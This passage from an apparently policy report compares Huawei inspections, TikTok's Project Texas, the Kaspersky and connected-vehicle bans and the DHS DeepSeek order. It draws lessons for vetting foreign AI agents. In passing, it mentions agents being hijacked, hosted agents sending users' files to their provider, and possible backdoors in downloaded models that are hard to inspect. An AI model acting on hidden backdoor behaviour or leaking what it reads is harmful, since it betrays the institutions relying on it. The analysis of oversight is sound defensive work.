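The British inspections produced no public evidence that the Chinese state had used Huawei's equipment to spy on or disrupt British networks. The most specific allegation concerns Australia. In December 2021 Bloomberg reported that Australian intelligence officers had found malicious code in a Huawei software update in 2012. Former officials told Bloomberg that the code recorded communications passing through the equipment, sent them to China and deleted itself after a few days. Huawei denied the allegation, and the technical evidence has not become public.

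If the account is accurate, it describes an attack that the centre in Banbury was poorly equipped to catch. Inspectors who examine each product every two years would have to be looking at the right update in the right week. They would also need to compare the binary with the source code they were given, since an attacker would have no reason to include the malicious part in that code.

### Project Texas step by step

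TikTok's case began in 2017, when ByteDance bought Musical.ly, a video app with many American users. It moved most of them to TikTok the following year. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government departments that reviews foreign takeovers, concluded that the deal threatened national security. In August 2020 President Trump ordered ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business. ByteDance challenged the order in court, and the two sides agreed to pause the case while they looked for another solution.

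TikTok submitted its final proposal, better known as Project Texas, on 23 August 2022. The name refers to the home state of its main American partner, the software company Oracle. TikTok (2024) said that the draft agreement was 90 pages long and that it had spent more than $2 billion on the protections. David Newman, a senior Justice Department official, described the terms in a sworn declaration in the TikTok court record (2024).

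The first step was to create a separate American unit, TikTok U.S. Data Security (USDS), to run the service day to day and control Americans' data. TikTok would still own USDS, but none of the unit's three directors could have ties to ByteDance. According to Lawfare, the directors were to report to CFIUS, not to ByteDance or TikTok's global business. The government could veto the directors, senior managers and other new employees.

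The second step was to move Americans' personal data to Oracle's servers in the United States, delete the copies held abroad and erase the data within 18 months of its creation. ByteDance could see this "protected data" only in situations agreed beforehand, such as a worldwide cyberattack. It could receive other data more freely, including anything users had made public or agreed to share, and encrypted names, phone numbers and email addresses used to route messages.

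Oracle's third task, after storing and guarding the data, was to inspect the source code, including the recommendation algorithm that selects each user's videos. ByteDance's engineers, some of them in China, would continue to write this code. Oracle had 180 days for a first review and would then check every change. If TikTok used code that Oracle had not reviewed, or broke the rules on protected data, the government could order it to suspend the American service, a power TikTok called a "kill switch".

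TikTok put much of the plan into effect voluntarily, although the government never signed it.

### Why the US government rejected the plan

The government's most basic objection was that Project Texas left ByteDance in place. Some data about Americans would still go to China, and ByteDance's executives would still have a say in running the American business. The D.C. Circuit (2024), the federal appeals court in Washington, recorded the government's other reasons when it upheld the law against TikTok. Officials did not trust ByteDance to keep the agreement and did not think they could catch it if it cheated. They also expected the staff of the American unit to give in to pressure from Beijing.

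The government doubted that Oracle could review the code properly. Newman said the code had an estimated two billion lines and that Oracle expected a review to take three years. To finish in 180 days, Oracle would have had to review about 11 million lines a day while ByteDance kept changing the code.

A complete review would not have satisfied the government either. TikTok's staff can promote a video to more viewers for reasons such as attracting users or pleasing an advertiser, and the same tool would work equally well for propaganda. An inspector could understand every line of the tool's code without learning how someone in Beijing planned to use it.

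TikTok replied that Oracle could speed up the review with industry-standard methods, and that no agreement of this kind had ever given a government such a strong right to shut down a business. It called the government's concerns unsubstantiated and pointed out that other companies operating in China also collect data about Americans. According to Arab News' *TikTok accuses federal agency of ‘political demagoguery’ in legal challenge*, TikTok said a senior Treasury official told it in March 2023 that the draft was not enough and that ByteDance would have to sell the business and move the source code out of China.

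TikTok's argument about the shutdown power doesn't address the problem of detecting violations. The government could use that power only if it discovered a violation, and it had just explained why it didn't expect to discover one. But the government's position left TikTok with no way to succeed. Better safeguards can't change the minds of officials who distrust a company and also believe that nobody can check its conduct, and a sale was the only remedy that didn't depend on trusting ByteDance.

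### The law and the Supreme Court's decision

The law that Congress passed in April 2024 prohibits app stores from distributing or updating any "foreign adversary controlled application", including TikTok, in the United States, and prohibits other companies from hosting it. It does not forbid people to use TikTok. The prohibition ends if the owner carries out a "qualified divestiture". For a divestiture to qualify, the president must find that a foreign adversary no longer controls the app and that its American business has no "operational relationship" with the former owner, including any cooperation on the recommendation algorithm or data sharing.

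TikTok argued that the law violated the constitutional right to free speech. In *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), decided on 17 January, the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law as applied to TikTok. The court assumed that the law affected speech, but found that Congress's purpose was to stop China from collecting personal data about 170 million American users, which had nothing to do with what people said on the app. The government therefore had to show only that this interest was important and that the law didn't burden much more speech than necessary.

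TikTok did not seriously dispute how much data it collected. With a user's permission, the app could read everything in the phone's contact list, including the names, photographs and job titles of people who had never used TikTok. The company argued that China was unlikely to demand this data because China had better ways to spy. The court answered that it owed "substantial deference" to Congress's predictions, especially on national security, where evidence is hard to get. It held that the government had reasonably inferred that China might use ByteDance in this way, even if China had not yet done so.

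The court did not decide whether the fear of hidden propaganda could have justified the law, because it was satisfied that Congress would have passed it over concerns about data alone. It relied only on the public record and warned that a law aimed at any other company would need its own examination. Justice Gorsuch, who agreed with the result but not all of the reasoning, considered alternatives to a forced sale. He thought that criminal penalties for TikTok's American employees would not deter Chinese agents, and that TikTok's software might be so large and complex that investigators could never detect a violation.

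The case establishes that Congress may act against a serious risk before anyone has proved misuse. It did not settle whether Project Texas would have worked, because the justices asked whether Congress had acted reasonably. That is much easier for a government to show than that inspection must fail.

The law also lets the president designate other apps, but it is poorly suited to AI agents because it covers apps with more than a million monthly users on which people can publish material for others to see. Kimi Claw, Moonshot's hosted agent service, works mostly on its customers' private files, so the president probably couldn't use this law against it, even if many officials connected their mailboxes to it.

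### Who controls TikTok's algorithm now

President Trump repeatedly delayed enforcement of the law while his administration arranged a deal. In January 2026 a new company, TikTok USDS Joint Venture, took over much of the American business. According to its founding statement, Silver Lake's *TikTok USDS Joint Venture LLC Established in Compliance with U.S. Regulatory Requirements*, Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi investor MGX each own 15%. ByteDance keeps 19.9%, just under the 20% at which the law treats a company as controlled by a foreign adversary. TikTok's global chief executive has one of the seven seats on the venture's board.

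| | Project Texas, as proposed in 2022 | The joint venture, since January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Owner of the American unit | ByteDance, through TikTok | ByteDance 19.9%, other investors 80.1% |
| Americans' data | On Oracle's US servers, with exceptions for sharing | On Oracle's US servers; any data returned to ByteDance not disclosed by May 2026 |
| Recommendation algorithm | ByteDance writes it and the American unit deploys it | ByteDance licenses it and the venture retrains, tests and updates it |
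| Code review | Oracle, on the US government's behalf | The venture, with Oracle's help |
| US government's powers | Veto over directors and staff, and a limited right to suspend the service | None mentioned in the founding statement |

According to Fortune (2026), the deal looked much like ByteDance's earlier plan. ByteDance's side of the business still runs TikTok's advertising, marketing and online shopping in the United States, according to Quartz (2026).

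The venture controls which version of the algorithm Americans use and can retrain it on American data, but ByteDance still owns the underlying technology. In letters of 29 May 2026, Senator Edward Markey (2026) asked the venture whether ByteDance had handed over the code once and for all or would continue to monitor it and send updates. He also asked whether the first code review was complete. Neither answer was public at that point, and Markey complained to Oracle that it had refused to brief his staff. The Oversight Board in Britain published its inspectors' findings every year, even when they embarrassed Huawei, whereas American users have only the venture's assurance that a review is taking place.

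Markey had opposed the 2024 law, but he considers the licence the kind of continuing relationship that Congress meant to end. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (2026), a Washington think tank that favours a hard line on China, objects that earlier attempts to audit TikTok stalled because there was so much code. Both criticisms are fair about the algorithm, but the change of ownership does help protect user data. The people who run the American service no longer work for a ByteDance subsidiary, so ByteDance can't simply instruct them to send it a user's data. However, the new owners are no better than the old ones at finding any hidden function in the licensed code.

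### Evidence that anyone misused TikTok's data

The public evidence against TikTok is stronger than the evidence against Huawei, but most of it concerns the company's own conduct. According to Open Terms Archive's *The TikTok saga*, ByteDance confirmed that employees had looked at journalists' data during an internal investigation. Former employees disclosed that colleagues had shared Americans' data on internal systems that ByteDance staff in China could access. The appeals court also cited press reports that ByteDance retained considerable control over the American unit after setting it up, and that employees continued to misuse data. TikTok told the Irish regulator for years that it stored no European data in China, then discovered that it had.

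The US government told the appeals court that ByteDance and TikTok had removed content outside China because Beijing demanded it. The judges noted that TikTok never squarely denied this. The government admitted that it had no specific intelligence that China had made TikTok manipulate what Americans saw.

This evidence shows that TikTok had broken its own rules on access and had sometimes described its systems incorrectly, which is a good reason to doubt a plan that depended on its honesty. It does not prove that the Chinese government obtained American users' data from the company.

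### What carries over to AI agents

Constant updates are a greater problem for inspecting agents than they were for inspecting Huawei or TikTok. Britain's inspectors aimed to look at each Huawei product every two years, while a company that hosts an agent can replace the model overnight. Markey describes a hypothetical case in which ByteDance sends an urgent security update with a hidden change to the algorithm. The venture must either install it without a proper review or leave its users exposed to hackers while it reads the code. An institution that uses foreign agent software will face the same choice, probably more often, because attackers keep finding new ways to hijack agents.

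Reading the code has become much cheaper since 2022. At ten tokens a line, TikTok's two billion lines come to 20 billion tokens. Enterprises in the Menlo survey pay an average of $0.70 per million tokens for closed models, so putting all the code through a model once would cost about $14,000. The true cost would be higher, because that average includes large discounts for repeated text and a careful reviewer would go over difficult passages many times. But even a hundred times as much, $1.4 million, is far less than the $2 billion that TikTok says it spent. An objection based on the amount of code is therefore much weaker today. Cheaper reading does not help with the promotion tool, because the danger is in how people use it. An agent has many such tools. For example, the function that emails a briefing to a colleague can also email it to a stranger.

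Huawei took a decade to match the inspected product to the installed one. Customers who download a model can do this almost trivially with a checksum, but customers of hosted agents can't, because they don't hold the file. Even a downloaded model is harder to inspect, because its parameters are billions of numbers that nobody wrote by hand, while Huawei's inspectors could read source code that people had written to be understood.

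Separation also works better for a downloaded model than for TikTok. TikTok told the appeals court that its American app could not compete if it stopped sharing data with the global platform, and each exception in Project Texas came from that dependence. An open-weight model needs nothing from its developer once the institution has the file. A hosted agent is harder to separate than TikTok, because its provider must receive the user's files for the agent to work on them.

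The British centre is an encouraging model for organising inspections. About 40 people examined one company's products for the whole country, so each phone company didn't have to hire its own experts. Ministries and power companies could share a centre for AI agents in the same way. But Huawei handed over its source code because it wanted to keep selling to Britain. A smaller country, or one that buys little from an AI company, may not get the same cooperation.

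Free speech and the difficulty of replacement matter much less for agents than they did in these cases. The TikTok law raised a free speech question because it affected an app on which 170 million Americans watched and published videos. A ministry that decides which software its own staff may use restricts nobody's right to publish, so it has far more freedom to refuse a product. Many agents are also easier to replace than mobile phone masts. Lindy, the assistant company, moved all its traffic from Anthropic's models to a Chinese one in June 2026, while Britain gave its operators more than seven years to replace Huawei's 5G equipment. A government can take the risk of permitting a foreign model on probation if its institutions can switch to another within weeks. Switching will become harder as agents build up years of memory and connections to other systems, so it is better to test a switch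 before an institution depends on the product.

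## The US rules on Kaspersky software and connected vehicles

The US Commerce Department barred Kaspersky's antivirus software in 2024 and certain Chinese and Russian car technology in 2025, using the same legal power both times. It based both decisions mostly on what the product could access and which government could give orders to its maker. The United States did not set up a laboratory like the one in Banbury or negotiate an arrangement like Project Texas before either ban.

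### The power behind both rules

In May 2019 President Trump signed Executive Order 13873, which declared a national emergency over foreign information and communications technology and let the commerce secretary block transactions in it. This power is known as the ICTS programme (for information and communications technology and services). The order is based on a 1977 law that presidents mostly use for economic sanctions, and the president has to renew the emergency every year.

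The final vehicle rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Securing the Information and Communications Technology and Services Supply Chain* (2025), repeats the order's two-part test. First, the technology must come from a person or company that a foreign adversary owns, controls or can direct, or that is under its jurisdiction. The Commerce Department's list of adversaries then consisted of China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and the Venezuelan politician Nicolás Maduro. Second, the transaction must pose an "undue or unacceptable" risk. That can be an undue risk of sabotage to American communications technology, an undue risk of catastrophic effects on critical infrastructure or the digital economy, or any other unacceptable risk to national security or Americans' safety.

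The test does not require proof that an adversary has already misused the product, and the last category is broad enough to cover almost anything with a network connection. But the secretary can negotiate safeguards that allow a transaction to go ahead, so a finding of risk does not have to lead to a ban.

The department can apply the test to one company or to a whole class of technology. A single company can see and answer the allegations against it, but the process is slow, and another supplier from the same country can take over the business. A rule for the whole class covers all those suppliers at once, including many that the department has never examined. The Kaspersky case ran from 2021 to June 2024, while the vehicle rule took ten and a half months from first notice to publication. When a commenter asked for a company-by-company approach to cars, the department replied that suppliers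 could restructure and become more embedded in the industry before it could act against them.

### The Kaspersky determination

Kaspersky is a cybersecurity company headquartered in Moscow. An antivirus program has to open every file on a computer, so it runs with very high permissions. It can delete files, sends suspicious ones to its maker for analysis, and receives frequent updates.

The department's June 2024 determination started from that privileged access and did not depend on how well the software caught viruses. The department argued that Russian law could oblige Kaspersky to help the government, which could use the company to collect American customers' files, install malicious software on their computers or withhold updates so that new malware got through. Other companies also built Kaspersky's code into their own products, where customers might not know it was there, as Cursor's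 customers did not know about Kimi.

Kaspersky had tried to answer such worries by moving much of its data processing to Switzerland and opening centres where outsiders could inspect its source code. It also offered to let an independent party check its updates. The department concluded that only a complete prohibition would be enough. Kaspersky complained that the decision reflected the political climate and theoretical concerns rather than an assessment of its products. That description is fair, because the department's case did not depend on finding anything wrong in the code. The department worried about orders that Kaspersky might receive later, which inspecting the current code can't rule out. A reviewer who checked every update could have caught some harmful ones, but careful review would have delayed protection against new viruses.

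In 2017 American newspapers reported that Russian hackers had obtained secret files from the home computer of a man who worked for the National Security Agency, and had found them through his Kaspersky software. Kaspersky disputed this, saying that its program had flagged an archive as malware and uploaded it in the normal way, that its founder had ordered the copy deleted, and that it had shared the files with nobody. Even on Kaspersky's account, the program sent secret American files to a Russian company while working as designed. A hosted AI agent can likewise send whatever it reads to the company that runs it.

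The ban required Kaspersky to stop new sales in the United States on 20 July 2024 and updates on 29 September, but it did not penalize people who kept using the software. That September, Kaspersky replaced its antivirus on many American customers' computers with another company's product, UltraAV. Some customers said they had received no warning. Kaspersky was trying to keep them protected, but the replacement also showed how much a software maker can quickly change on a customer's computer.

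### From the first notice to the final vehicle rule

On 1 March 2024 the department published 35 questions about connected vehicles and named six systems it might regulate: operating systems, telematics (the units that exchange data with the maker), driver assistance, automated driving, satellite and cellular links, and battery management. Carmakers, suppliers, two foreign governments and others sent 57 comments, many asking for a narrower rule.

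The Bureau of Industry and Security's September 2024 proposal, *Securing the Information and Communications Technology and Services Supply Chain* (2024), reduced the six systems to two, connectivity and automated driving. It still covered nearly every new vehicle sold in the country, from motorcycles to the heaviest trucks. After receiving another 101 comments, the department published the final rule on 16 January 2025, and it took effect on 17 March. The final rule excludes vehicles over 10,000 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes). The department called the risks from Chinese and Russian technology in commercial vehicles "grave" and said it would write a separate rule for them. The final rule therefore does not cover buses, although Norwegian engineers have since tested Chinese ones for remote access.

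### What the rule covers

A vehicle connectivity system is any hardware or software in the car that directly enables radio communication above 450 megahertz, including mobile networks, Wi-Fi and Bluetooth. The definition excludes key fobs and devices that only receive signals, such as satellite navigation and ordinary radios.

An automated driving system can do all the driving for a sustained period, at least under certain conditions. This corresponds to levels 3 to 5 on the car industry's six-step scale. The definition excludes level 2 software, even though it can also steer and brake the car while a person supervises.

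| Item | Treatment if it has a Chinese or Russian link | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Connectivity software | Banned in new cars | Model year 2027 |
| Automated-driving software | Banned in new cars | Model year 2027 |
| Connectivity hardware | Import banned | Model year 2030, or 1 January 2029 for parts without a model year |
| Any connected car sold by a Chinese- or Russian-controlled maker | Sale banned, whoever supplied the parts | Model year 2027 |
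| Cameras, radar and lidar (laser sensors) | Allowed | – |
| Firmware, the basic software built into a hardware part | Outside the software ban | – |

Some commenters wanted lidar on the list because Chinese companies supply so much of it. The department agreed that lidar carried some risk but noted that sensors rarely have their own connection to the outside world. A Chinese camera can therefore stay in an American car as long as the parts that send its pictures out of the car have no Chinese link. Restricting those parts costs far less than replacing every sensor, but it works only if the permitted parts cannot corrupt the restricted ones, a technical assumption that someone would have to test.

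### How the department decides that a part is Chinese or Russian

The connected vehicle rule applies to technology from anyone "owned by, controlled by, or subject to the jurisdiction or direction of" China (including Hong Kong and Macau) or Russia. It sets no minimum shareholding. Commenters asked for the 50% threshold that the Justice Department was proposing for its rule on bulk personal data. The Commerce Department refused because a company could adjust its ownership to stay below any fixed threshold while Beijing kept practical control.

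The final text includes dozens of worked examples. In one, a 1% "special management share" counts as control if it lets the Chinese government appoint a director and veto major decisions. In another, a company needs the approval of 75% of its board for any important decision, and three of its eight directors are Chinese citizens living under Chinese jurisdiction. The company counts as Chinese-controlled because those three directors, with 37.5% of the votes, can block any such decision.

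Location counts as well as ownership, so a subsidiary wholly owned by an American carmaker is under Chinese jurisdiction if it writes software in China. A non-Chinese company's product doesn't count as Chinese just because the company employs Chinese citizens in a third country. This limit is sensible, since many software teams in California would otherwise fail the test.

One component can disqualify a product. If a single module of an automated-driving program comes from a Chinese company, the whole program counts as Chinese. The department rejected a percentage allowance because a supplier could pad its program with extra code until the Chinese share looked small.

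### Open-source and older software

The connected-vehicle rule exempts open-source software, even if people in China or Russia contributed to it. The exemption applies only if users can obtain all the human-readable source code and study, change and redistribute it. It ends if a company modifies the code for its own product and keeps the changes private. The Bureau of Industry and Security said it could not judge individual contributors, and it relied on the openness of the code to expose anything malicious.

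The department added the words "in its entirety" with AI in mind. It explained that a neural network does not qualify if its makers call it open source but don't share all the source code or training data. None of the sixteen open AI releases that Mozilla examined would meet that standard.

Under a separate exemption, software components that a Chinese or Russian entity wrote before 17 March 2026 can stay in American cars, provided that no entity under a foreign adversary's control has "maintained, augmented, or otherwise altered" them since. Companies had argued that they could not trace who wrote every part of code built up over many years. The deadline gave them a year to buy the rights to Chinese code and take over its maintenance.

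This exemption gives more weight to who can still change a program than to who first wrote it. The department accepted the risk that the old code already contains a hidden flaw, in return for removing the Chinese company's ability to add a new one. It did not exempt hardware because it thought flaws were harder to find in chips than in software, which engineers keep testing and can repair across a whole fleet, and because old hardware designs could remain on the road for decades.

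### Declarations, authorisations and enforcement

Carmakers and importers of connectivity hardware must send the department a declaration of conformity for each model year or calendar year. In it, they certify that the covered technology has no prohibited Chinese or Russian link and that they have investigated their suppliers. The duty applies if there is any foreign interest in the technology, such as a licence or maintenance contract, with exceptions for older code, open-source code and ordinary foreign shareholdings. Companies have 60 days to update the declaration if something important changes.

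The proposal would have made companies submit a full list of parts and software components. Carmakers objected that this was expensive and would expose trade secrets, so the final rule only requires companies to keep supporting records and produce them on request. Companies may also rely on their suppliers' statements.

Compliance with a ban based on origin is also hard to verify. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, a single car can have hundreds of suppliers, and manufacturers usually know their direct suppliers well but know much less about the companies that supply them. Few manufacturers know where all their software comes from, and public records often don't reveal a company's ties to China. The Commerce Department can demand documents and warn other companies when it finds a prohibited supplier, but it mostly relies on carmakers to investigate honestly and on suppliers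 to tell them the truth.

A company needs an authorisation to do anything the rule prohibits. General authorisations cover low-risk situations that the department announces publicly, and companies can use them without applying. The September proposal suggested allowing them for fewer than 1,000 vehicles a year, or for cars used only for display or testing. Companies must apply for a specific authorisation, which the department decides case by case and can attach conditions to. They can appeal a refusal and ask for an advisory opinion on a planned deal. Violations can bring civil penalties, and under the 1977 law a wilful violation can lead to a $1 million fine and 20 years in prison. Car dealers have no duties under the rule.

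### The department's scenarios

The first group of scenarios concerns data. A connected car records where it goes and may record voices and faces, and its telematics unit sends some of this to the maker. Location data gathered from many cars over months could reveal where sites such as power stations and depots are and how they operate. Data from police, ambulance or military fleets could show how many vehicles they have and how quickly they respond. A compromised system might also copy personal information from the driver's phone, which an intelligence service could use for blackmail.

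Some of this would not require a hidden function. The department cited a Chinese carmaker operating in the United States whose privacy policy stated that it might transfer customers' data to its Chinese headquarters. Moonshot's terms gave it similar freedom with Kimi users' files.

The second group concerns control. An adversary might switch off an engine, apply the brakes or show the driver false information. An update to an automated-driving system could make the car open a door while moving. If many cars stopped at once, they could block a bridge or tunnel, and the effect would be worse if they belonged to repair crews or emergency services. The department also described malware that spreads from a car to the networks the car connects to as it travels.

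Some of these scenarios are harder for the attacker than others. To obtain location data, the attacker only needs the company to pass on a copy of what it already collects. Stopping thousands of cars on the same day would require control over many vehicles of one make, and would immediately reveal who had done it. China would probably save such an attack for a war or a serious crisis, so years without an incident are weak evidence that it is impossible. The same reasoning applies to an AI agent at an electricity company.

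### How strong the evidence was

The department admitted that many of its risks were "forward-looking". It gave no example of China or Russia using a connected car to spy on Americans or harm them.

To illustrate the technical danger, the department described researchers who had broken into a carmaker's connectivity system by disturbing the voltage of its processor. They unlocked features such as faster acceleration and gained access to private data. The attack shows how much the system controls, but it requires physical access to the car. The department also cited an industry report in which remote attacks made up 95% of malicious activity against vehicles in 2023.

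The Bureau of Industry and Security relied on hacking cases to show that the Chinese and Russian governments were willing to act. A Chinese state group called Volt Typhoon had hidden in the networks of American infrastructure operators. Russian intelligence had put malware into an update from the software company SolarWinds, which affected more than 18,000 users, including nine federal agencies. Both cases are well documented and show intent. But SolarWinds is an American company, and Volt Typhoon did not need its victims to buy Chinese products, so the cases are better evidence that software updates are dangerous than that a ban on Chinese suppliers would stop Chinese spies. The ban does remove the easiest version of the attack, in which the government can order the supplier to send a malicious update.

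One commenter called the threats hypothetical and argued that Chinese and Russian companies had good reason to avoid an act that could start a conflict. The department replied that a government might decide the strategic gain was worth the risk. A government preparing for war might decide that, but the rule does not estimate the probability of such a war or of any other scenario.

### Why the department didn't accept standards or testing instead

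Several commenters proposed technical alternatives. One was to exempt products that met ISO/SAE 21434, an international standard under which engineers identify the parts of a car that most need protection and assess the threats to them. Another was to copy American vehicle safety rules, under which manufacturers test their own products against minimum requirements. A third was to let carmakers build cars in China if they designed the covered systems independently, could verify that nobody had altered the hardware or software, held their own security keys and monitored the cars afterwards.

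The department refused to accept any of these as a general substitute. It said the standard was not enough by itself and that safety rules did not address threats from foreign governments. A good reason for this, which the department only partly spelled out, is that a cybersecurity standard mostly helps to keep outsiders from breaking in, while a manufacturer that sends out the updates and holds the keys already has access.

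It also thought some of the technology was inherently hard to inspect. Automated-driving software can include a neural network, so no single line of code determines how the car will react in a given situation. Even the company that buys the system probably doesn't know what data it was trained on. The models inside AI agents are hard to inspect for the same reasons.

Yet the department stated that a combination of controls could successfully reduce the national security risk, and it listed conformity with standards, outside audits, extra reporting and controls on how a company is governed. Under the vehicle rule, a company can offer these when it applies for a specific authorisation, which is an exception to the ban, but it carries the burden of proof. The weakness is that the department decides each case itself and has published no score or test that would let a company know it had passed.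 The department was also looking for standards that might one day free companies from filing declarations.

### Polestar and the Lincoln Nautilus

The restrictions on software and on Chinese-controlled carmakers began to apply with model-year 2027 cars, which went on sale in 2026.

Polestar is a Swedish electric-car brand controlled by the Chinese car group Geely and its founder. In 2024 it warned that the proposed rule would effectively stop it from selling cars in the United States, including those built in South Carolina. In 2026 the department refused it an authorisation. Building cars in America didn't exempt Polestar, because the rule treats the seller's ownership as a risk in itself. The department argued that a carmaker has direct access to every system in the car before the sale, with hardly any outside supervision, so it could interfere even with parts from a trusted supplier.

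Ford is an American company, but it applied for an authorisation for the Lincoln Nautilus, a luxury car that it builds in Hangzhou with a Chinese partner and ships to the United States. Nobody suspects Ford of working for Beijing, but the rule treats a factory in China that installs connectivity hardware and software as a supplier of them, even if the design is American. An authorisation with conditions seems better suited to Ford than to Polestar. Ford could, for example, load and check the final software after the cars arrive in the United States. Polestar's problem is its ownership, which testing its cars wouldn't change.

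### The bill in Congress

A future administration could weaken the vehicle rule or grant generous authorisations, so some members of Congress want to put the ban into law. The Senate Commerce Committee approved one such bill on 22 July 2026, according to Roll Call's *Bill to ban certain Chinese cars approved by Senate panel* (2026). *US senators clash over scope of Chinese connected-vehicle ban* (Li, 2026) reported that the committee's chairman, Ted Cruz, warned that the bill would need substantial revisions before it could pass.

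In early December, two Republicans and two Democrats from the House and Senate announced an agreement on the Connected Vehicle Security Act of 2026. The bill would ban the import, manufacture and sale of connected vehicles, software and hardware with links to China, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar, Dingell Lead Bipartisan, Bicameral Agreement to Ban Chinese Vehicles* (2026). EconoTimes' *Teamsters Endorse Connected-Vehicle Security Bill With House Review Possible* (2026) reports that the latest House text also covers Russia, Iran and North Korea, with restrictions on vehicles and software from 2027 and on hardware from 2030. Vimal (2026), in *US lawmakers agree to ban vehicles tied to China and foreign adversaries*, reports that the draft would also ban resale, which the existing rule does not.

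The agreement is not yet law. On 4 December, IANS's *US lawmakers reach deal to ban Chinese-linked vehicles* (2026) reported that neither chamber had passed the bill, which both must pass and the president must sign. The first prohibitions would start on 1 January 2027, according to IANS's *US lawmakers agree on China vehicle curbs* (2026). If Congress keeps to that date, it has less than four weeks to pass the bill.

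### Narrower limits in China, Poland and Germany

China was the first of these countries to treat another's cars as a security risk. In 2021 its military barred Teslas from its sites because of their cameras, and some government offices and local authorities also restricted them. Tesla began storing its Chinese customers' data in China, and some of the restrictions ended after its cars passed a data security audit in 2024. China therefore used local data storage and testing to admit a foreign product it had first kept out of sensitive places, although it had more leverage than most countries because Tesla has a large factory in Shanghai.

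Poland bars Chinese cars from military sites but allows people to buy them and drive them elsewhere. Germany has responded with a risk analysis, a weaker step than banning the cars from military sites or from sale.

Keeping cars away from a base costs little and stops their cameras and microphones from recording there. It doesn't stop a manufacturer from tracking officers who drive home in its cars, or from disabling cars on a motorway. A country that mostly fears espionage at known sites can reasonably choose the Polish approach, but one that takes the American scenario of mass disruption seriously needs a wider rule, which will cost its drivers more.

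### The charge of protectionism

American carmakers would face much tougher competition if cheap Chinese electric cars could enter the country freely. The United States already put a 100% tariff on those cars in 2024. China's government says the United States is defining national security too broadly in order to protect American industry. One commenter on the rule asked the department to avoid "politicization" and drop every prohibition aimed at China.

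The bill's sponsors make this charge easy to believe because they cite economic reasons as well as security ones. In the announcement from the House Select Committee on China, Representative John Moolenaar started with American manufacturing and "predatory trade practices" before saying that Chinese cars collect data. Senator Bernie Moreno spoke of "automotive fentanyl" and lost working-class jobs. Senator Elissa Slotkin called the matter "an issue of both economic and national security", as IANS reported. Trade unions and the main association of vehicle suppliers support the bill.

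The department replied that it had written the rule "strictly on national security grounds" and that existing trade measures did not address data collection or remote control. A tariff on Chinese cars reduces their number in the United States but does not affect Chinese modems installed in American cars.

The details of the rule mostly support the department. A rule designed to shelter American industry would be unlikely to have dropped batteries and lidar, in which Chinese suppliers are strong competitors, or to have caused American companies like Ford so much trouble. The department also let old Chinese code stay once someone else maintained it. The ban on Chinese-controlled carmakers is harder to separate from protectionism, because it applies even if every regulated part comes from elsewhere. There is a security argument for the ban, but domestic competitors would also want it.

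A measure can protect both jobs and security, and lawmakers who care about jobs may still be right about the risk. Future decisions on authorisations will be better evidence of motive than speeches. If the department refuses to authorise a company that has put all its software, updates and data beyond Chinese control, and the department can't say how Beijing could still cause harm, the security explanation will be hard to believe.

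## Government bans on foreign AI products

On 19 October 2026 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) published an order that bars federal civilian agencies from buying DeepSeek's products and requires them to remove any they already have. The order also covers products that other companies built with DeepSeek's models. Unlike the Kaspersky and vehicle rules, it governs only what the government buys and runs. The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026) reports that private businesses and individuals can keep using DeepSeek.

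### The law behind the DeepSeek order

In 2017 DHS told federal agencies to stop using Kaspersky's software, seven years before the Commerce Department barred it from the whole American market. Congress followed with the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which set up a permanent procedure for such decisions. Mayer Brown's *DNI Issues First FASCSA Exclusion And Removal Order Against Acronis AG* (2025) explains that an interagency council investigates a supplier and can recommend that the government stop buying from it, remove its products, or both. The homeland security secretary can then issue an order for civilian agencies, the defence secretary for military systems and the director of national intelligence for intelligence systems. Each can also change or ignore the recommendation.

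The supplier has 30 days to respond to the recommendation. If the government issues an order, the supplier has 60 days after notice to appeal to the D.C. Circuit, the court that upheld the TikTok law. The council never publishes its recommendations. The government issued its first order under the act in September 2025, against the Swiss software company Acronis, and gave no reasons. The government can therefore use the act against companies from countries that aren't rivals, and outsiders may learn very little about why.

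### What agencies and contractors must do

DHS dated the order 24 July, almost three months before it became public. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) quotes the main terms. Agencies had to exclude DeepSeek and its affiliates from purchases immediately, including those made through approved-product lists and government online markets. They also had to remove products they already had immediately or ask for an exception. The order doesn't cover national security systems or the separate systems that hold the most closely guarded intelligence.

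The ban covers agencies including the Treasury, the State Department and the Justice Department, as well as their contractors and subcontractors, according to *US bans DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* (Woollacott, 2026). Contractors whose contracts contain the standard clause on these orders must make a "reasonable inquiry" into what they use for the government's work. If they find a banned product, Mayer Brown explains, they have three business days to report it and then ten more to describe what they are doing about it. The clause doesn't guarantee compensation for replacing the product, which gives contractors some reason not to search thoroughly.

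An agency that wants an exception must apply in writing within 60 days of the order's issuance and give a "compelling justification", such as damage to an essential task, along with any other safeguards it proposes. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, part of DHS, decides whether to grant the exception. Bot Mutiny notes that DHS didn't specify how to count the 60 days. Counted from 24 July, they ended on 22 September, before the public knew about the order. Counted from the order's printing in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, they would end on 19 December. The earlier date seems more likely, because the agencies presumably received the order in July.

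Until agencies have removed everything, DHS encourages them to monitor traffic in and out of their networks, log possible data theft and flag unusual activity.

### DHS's reasons and China's reply

DHS described several "threat vectors". DeepSeek's servers are in China, where the authorities have broad legal powers to access private companies' systems. Users give DeepSeek personal information when they create an account, and officials or vendors could send it sensitive data in their prompts. DHS also warned that the models "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities", according to BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. banning Chinese AI DeepSeek from government agency IT systems* (2026).

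Most of these reasons apply only to DeepSeek's hosted service. An agency that ran a downloaded model on its own machines wouldn't need an account, and its prompts wouldn't go to China. It also wouldn't use the iPhone app, which is the subject of the NowSecure research that DHS cited on vulnerabilities. A downloaded model still carries risks, including a possible backdoor, but NowSecure's findings don't cover them.

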